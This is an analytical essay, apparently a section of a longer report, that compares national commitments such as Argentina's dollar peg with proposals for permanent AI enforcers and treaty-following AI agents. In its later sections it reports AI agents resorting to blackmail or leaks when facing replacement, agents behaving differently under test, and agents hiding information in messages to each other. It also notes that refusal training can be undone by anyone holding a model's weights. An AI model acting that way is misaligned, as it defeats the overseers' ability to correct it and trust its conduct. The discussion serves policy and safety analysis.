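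On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented but its reach limited. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful are on the list, among them the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. It is keeping its veto in the UN Security Council and the largest voting share in the World Bank. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect that Washington may reverse some withdrawals before they take effect and a later president may rejoin other bodies. The United Nations University, which published their brief, is also on the list, but it has no member states, so there is no US membership to end.

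## Enforcement by superintelligent AI, and what the national record predicts

States leave organizations and come back partly because their governments change. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think people may one day be able to build enforcers that stay the same for as long as their founders wish. They have in mind future systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly every field.

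### An institution that keeps to its constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals could be almost anything, from reverence for a religion to a ban on certain weapons or a rule that people decide matters by vote. They call a feature of the future locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. They assume only human-level AI, so the argument does not depend on superintelligence.

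A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought, and later judges have to guess the rest. Finnveden and colleagues would instead store a mind, such as a detailed computer copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. When a new dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, whose views could not have changed since the founding, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling. Keeping identical copies in many places would protect the stored mind against accidents.

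Learning the facts might change the judge's values, so the institution could brief several copies in different ways and compare their rulings. It could also reset its working systems often to a tested state, and have systems that had learned less check those that had learned more. Majority votes would correct most random errors. If each of five copies errs independently in 1 case out of 100, the majority errs in about 1 out of 100,000. But if the same argument misleads all five, the vote is no better than a single copy. To prevent this, the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. This could preserve values that would not survive reflection.

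Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons why states have not lasted like this in the past, and explain why each might stop applying. The last column of the table adds a comparable event from the national record.

| Source of instability | Historical example | Why it might disappear | Comparable national case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Military defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals | The United States cut off Panama's dollars in 1988 |
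| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents | Argentina settled with the holdout funds under a new president |
| New technology and social change | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could keep its lead or limit inventions | Wider voting rights weakened the commitment to gold |
| Rebellion from within | Security forces launched coups or let them happen | Automated forces would not change sides | Protests helped bring down Argentina's government in 2001 |

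They are least certain that AI systems can be given the intended goals and that those goals can be kept from drifting. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They make few claims about whether anyone would want to build such an institution, but they do suggest a motive. Nations with different values could design AI systems to embody a compromise and arm them to enforce it, which could solve the commitment problems that now keep such nations from trusting each other.

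### Treaties that AI agents would carry out

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list "commitment technology" among the developments that could fix particular values in place. Two nations might verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty, or have third-party "treaty bots" enforce it. Such commitments could be strongly binding and last indefinitely.

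*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) makes a more modest proposal for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps without detailed supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless that meant breaking a designated treaty. Before acting, it would find the relevant provisions, weigh the possible readings, consult the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was above an agreed limit, it would refuse. For example, an agent bound by a ban on cyberattacks against power grids would refuse an order to attack one.

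Without such limits, AI agents could weaken existing treaties. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, tell the press about them or worry about prosecution, but an obedient agent would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A government that meant to comply with a treaty would also struggle to prove that its agents were not breaking it.

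They expect treaty-following agents to need less intrusive inspection than other arms-control arrangements do. The agents might also make some promises "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading country's promise to share the gains from AI with countries that have fallen behind. That promise is time-inconsistent, because the leader has less reason to share once its lead is secure.

AI systems are already fairly good at legal argument. In a 2025 international-law competition for students, anonymous AI-written submissions earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the right method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. Training that rewards a model for pleasing its users may also produce strained readings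 in favour of the government that deploys it. Two countries' AI agents could then refuse different orders under the same text, just as the EU court and national constitutional courts read the same treaties differently.

### Which links would still need people

A human enforcer relies on others for information, interpretation, execution, assets and a large enough penalty. How much of this reliance AI would remove depends mainly on whether one institution already dominates the world.

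| Link | While several states run their own AI systems | Once one AI institution is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States must admit inspectors and reveal their data centres | The institution can watch everyone without consent |
| Interpretation | States must accept one reading or a common tribunal | Stored AI judges decide |
| Execution | Each government must leave its agents' limits in place | Automated officials and forces act without human staff |
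| Assets | States must put something valuable beyond their own reach | The institution runs its own energy and production |
| Penalty | Other states must be able and willing to impose one | The institution has overwhelming force |

A dominant institution could watch a population cheaply. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, computing power at least similar to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, already far less than a team of human guards would be paid to do the same in a rich country. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold per decade. At those rates, the same AI would cost between about $290 and $14,600 a year ten years later.

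Rival states cannot watch each other so easily. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who were not persuaded might start a war to stop the United States. They would need to know that the AI systems they have seen obey the promised limits, and that there are no others. Checking for hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, and inspections could also show the adversaries how to build better AI.

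Until a superintelligent AI is dominant, enforcement is weakest at execution, when agents must refuse to carry out a forbidden task. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. A government that runs its own agents may well have that access. It could also give the task to people, or to agents in another department that the treaty does not cover.

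The penalty for breaking a promise also has to grow with the gain from breaking it. By Fearon's rule for tying hands, a government that gains 10 from keeping a promise and 15 from breaking it needs a penalty above 5. If a lead in AI raises the gain from breaking it to 1,000, the penalty must exceed 990. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. Sunk costs do not help either, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to incur them and avoid war until it is strong enough to win easily.

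Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to remove the option altogether, for example with AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or will not do so on request. They think this would fully reassure adversaries who could verify it, but that it is beyond present techniques. In practice, less reassurance might be enough for adversaries who doubt that a decisive lead is possible or who expect to catch up, because they need only believe that a preventive war isn't worth the risk.

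Once dominant, an institution would hardly need the population's cooperation. People would have influence mostly at its founding, when the major powers would have to agree to create it, and afterwards only to the extent that its constitution let them vote.

### Who can switch it off

AI agents have the same weakness as the bet in Schelling's house sale, since whoever can shut an agent down or retrain it can undo its commitment. If the government that made the promise has that power, its partners still have to trust the government. Several states could hold the power jointly, just as two governments must both agree to cancel the survival clause of an investment treaty, but any one of them could then block a correction that went against its interests. If nobody has the power, the promise is as strong as the machine, and any mistake in it is just as hard to undo.

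If nobody can switch off the machines that enforce a promise, those machines must reliably stay within their limits, and the test results that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite are discouraging. A range of leading AI agents resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking sensitive information when they faced replacement or when their company changed direction, often against direct orders. Attackers can also hijack an agent with deceptive inputs, and some models change their behaviour when they recognize a test, so passing a test does not guarantee good conduct afterwards.

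Having copies check each other may not solve this, because votes and mutual supervision work much less well if the copies can coordinate. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that agents could hide information, such as ways around a treaty's limits, in their messages to one another.

These failures count mainly against relying on AI enforcers before one institution is dominant, while rival companies and states are in a hurry. They do not refute Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that a dominant institution would have no competitors and so could spend as long as it liked on slow and expensive testing.

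### What the national record predicts

National commitments have often met shocks their designers did not plan for. Argentina's 1991 law did not allow for a strong dollar combined with a Brazilian devaluation, and Panama adopted the dollar without expecting that the United States would one day stop supplying it. We can predict with some confidence that any rule meant to last for generations will meet such a shock. But the record does not show that most commitments fail, since Hong Kong kept its peg and Panama kept the dollar through severe slumps.

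The evidence that high exit costs delay correction is narrower. It comes chiefly from Argentina, which passed up its best chance to leave its dollar peg in 1996 and 1997 and then left in the middle of a collapse. Models of escape clauses also suggest that high exit costs cause delay, but a government may stay in a commitment because it correctly thinks the commitment is worthwhile.

The option to leave has also let countries correct mistakes, whether the mistake was joining or leaving. Britain left the gold standard in 1931 and did not return, while 40 to 50 percent of the states that withdraw from an international organization later rejoin it. Many of them rejoined after electing a government with different aims, so their return does not prove that leaving was a mistake. It does show that a new government could reverse the earlier decision, whichever government was wrong.

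AI might make shocks more frequent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. A constitution written at the start of such a decade would have to fit conditions its drafters could hardly foresee. Argentina's peg became badly unsuited to its economy within about eight years, even at the ordinary pace of change.

However, the record is a poor guide to how long an AI enforcer would last. National commitments failed because ministers, voters, judges, soldiers or depositors acted, and these proposals would make the enforcer independent of all of them. The record is better evidence that people would want a way out than that they would find one.

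### When nobody can leave

In the earlier example, the expected loss was 1.8 with a usable exit from the rule and 3.4 without one, leaving credibility aside. That example covered a single period, after which the government could start again. Under a permanent rule, a bad fit would also be permanent. If circumstances had a 1 percent chance each year of making the rule harmful, the chance of this happening within 70 years would be about one half, and the chance of avoiding it for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. The enforcer could lower the yearly risk by preventing changes that would make the rule fit badly, but this would be the stagnation that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

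Perfect enforcement could also stop people from showing that a rule is wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that human authorities detect and punish only some offences. AI agents that caught every offence could end civil disobedience, and people who challenged a law might face penalties before a court had heard them. The supremacy of EU law goes back to a case that began when a man refused to pay an electricity bill of about 1,900 lire. An automatic system would have taken the money from his account, and the case might never have reached a court. Designers could reduce this danger by suspending penalties during an appeal, but they would have to plan for this beforehand.

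Kolt also warns that perfect enforcement would give great power to whoever controls the agents, and that agents may come to write the rules that bind them. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models lists several of those models as authors, alongside five employees. If an enforcer interprets and rewrites its own mandate, the founders have committed themselves to its future judgment rather than to the text they agreed on.

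AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a lasting commitment must also pass from one generation to the next. Patell and Guest describe a rule under which each system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same limits. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve and dangerous if it worked. The rule would suppress developers' ability to change an AI system's goals, which they rely on to prevent accidents. The same method could lock in malicious or badly chosen principles.

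### Exceptions, attacks and promises worth keeping forever

Defenders of a permanent enforcer can reply that it need not be rigid. An AI enforcer with good information might apply Bordo and Schwartz's test for a believable exception to far more complicated conditions, such as whether a government had caused its own crisis. Investment tribunals gave opposite answers to that question in Argentina's case, whereas copies of one stored judge might at least agree. This is a good reply to the problem of unforeseen facts, but it does not help if the founders' values were mistaken, because the judge would apply those values faithfully to every exception.

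Another reply is that if everyone knew a government could not break its promise, nobody would gain by betting against it, and the self-fulfilling crises in Obstfeld's models could not happen. But Argentina had been in recession for at least two and a half years before heavy withdrawals of deposits began in 2001. An unbreakable peg would have prevented the bank run but left the country with an overvalued currency.

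The case for permanence is strongest when nobody could repair the damage from a broken promise. Suppose an irrevocable weapons ban has a 20 percent chance of being a mistake, with a loss of 5. Its expected loss is 1. If a revocable ban has a 1 percent chance of failing and allowing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss is 10, so permanence is clearly better. For an exchange-rate rule, a collapse might mean a loss of only 20. The same 1 percent chance then gives an expected loss of 0.2, so it is better to keep the exit. Even for weapons, it would be hard to decide what a ban should cover, since much of the research behind dangerous weapons has other uses.

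Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could prevent a revolution, for example, but still accept the result of an election. The people would keep a formal exit, but they would depend on the enforcer to count the votes honestly and obey a result that reduced its own powers. If it did not, they could no longer turn to the army or the courts.

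### Humanity has no outside

A nation that leaves a commitment still has other nations to turn to. When Zimbabwe's new currency failed, people went on using US dollars. Bulgaria gave up its currency board for a larger central bank, and Argentina found new foreign lenders soon after it settled with the old ones. If an AI institution governed everyone, there would be no foreign currency, lender or ally.

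Other nations also give people a comparison. Eichengreen and Sachs could argue that leaving the gold standard helped recovery in the 1930s, but only by comparing countries that had left with countries that had not. Finnveden and colleagues report the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer societies were visibly richer and happier. Under a single worldwide enforcer, people might be worse off for centuries with no example to show them that another arrangement would work better.

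This difference matters much less before any system is dominant. A treaty that binds only two countries' agents leaves the rest of the world as it was, and either country can still withdraw, retrain its agents or turn them off. But the shift to dominance may have no clear date. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and become more stable later, without ever deciding to be permanent. Argentina's peg also became harder to leave with each new dollar loan.

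Space could in principle give people somewhere else to go. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorized space travel, because people who left could build a civilization strong enough to threaten it.
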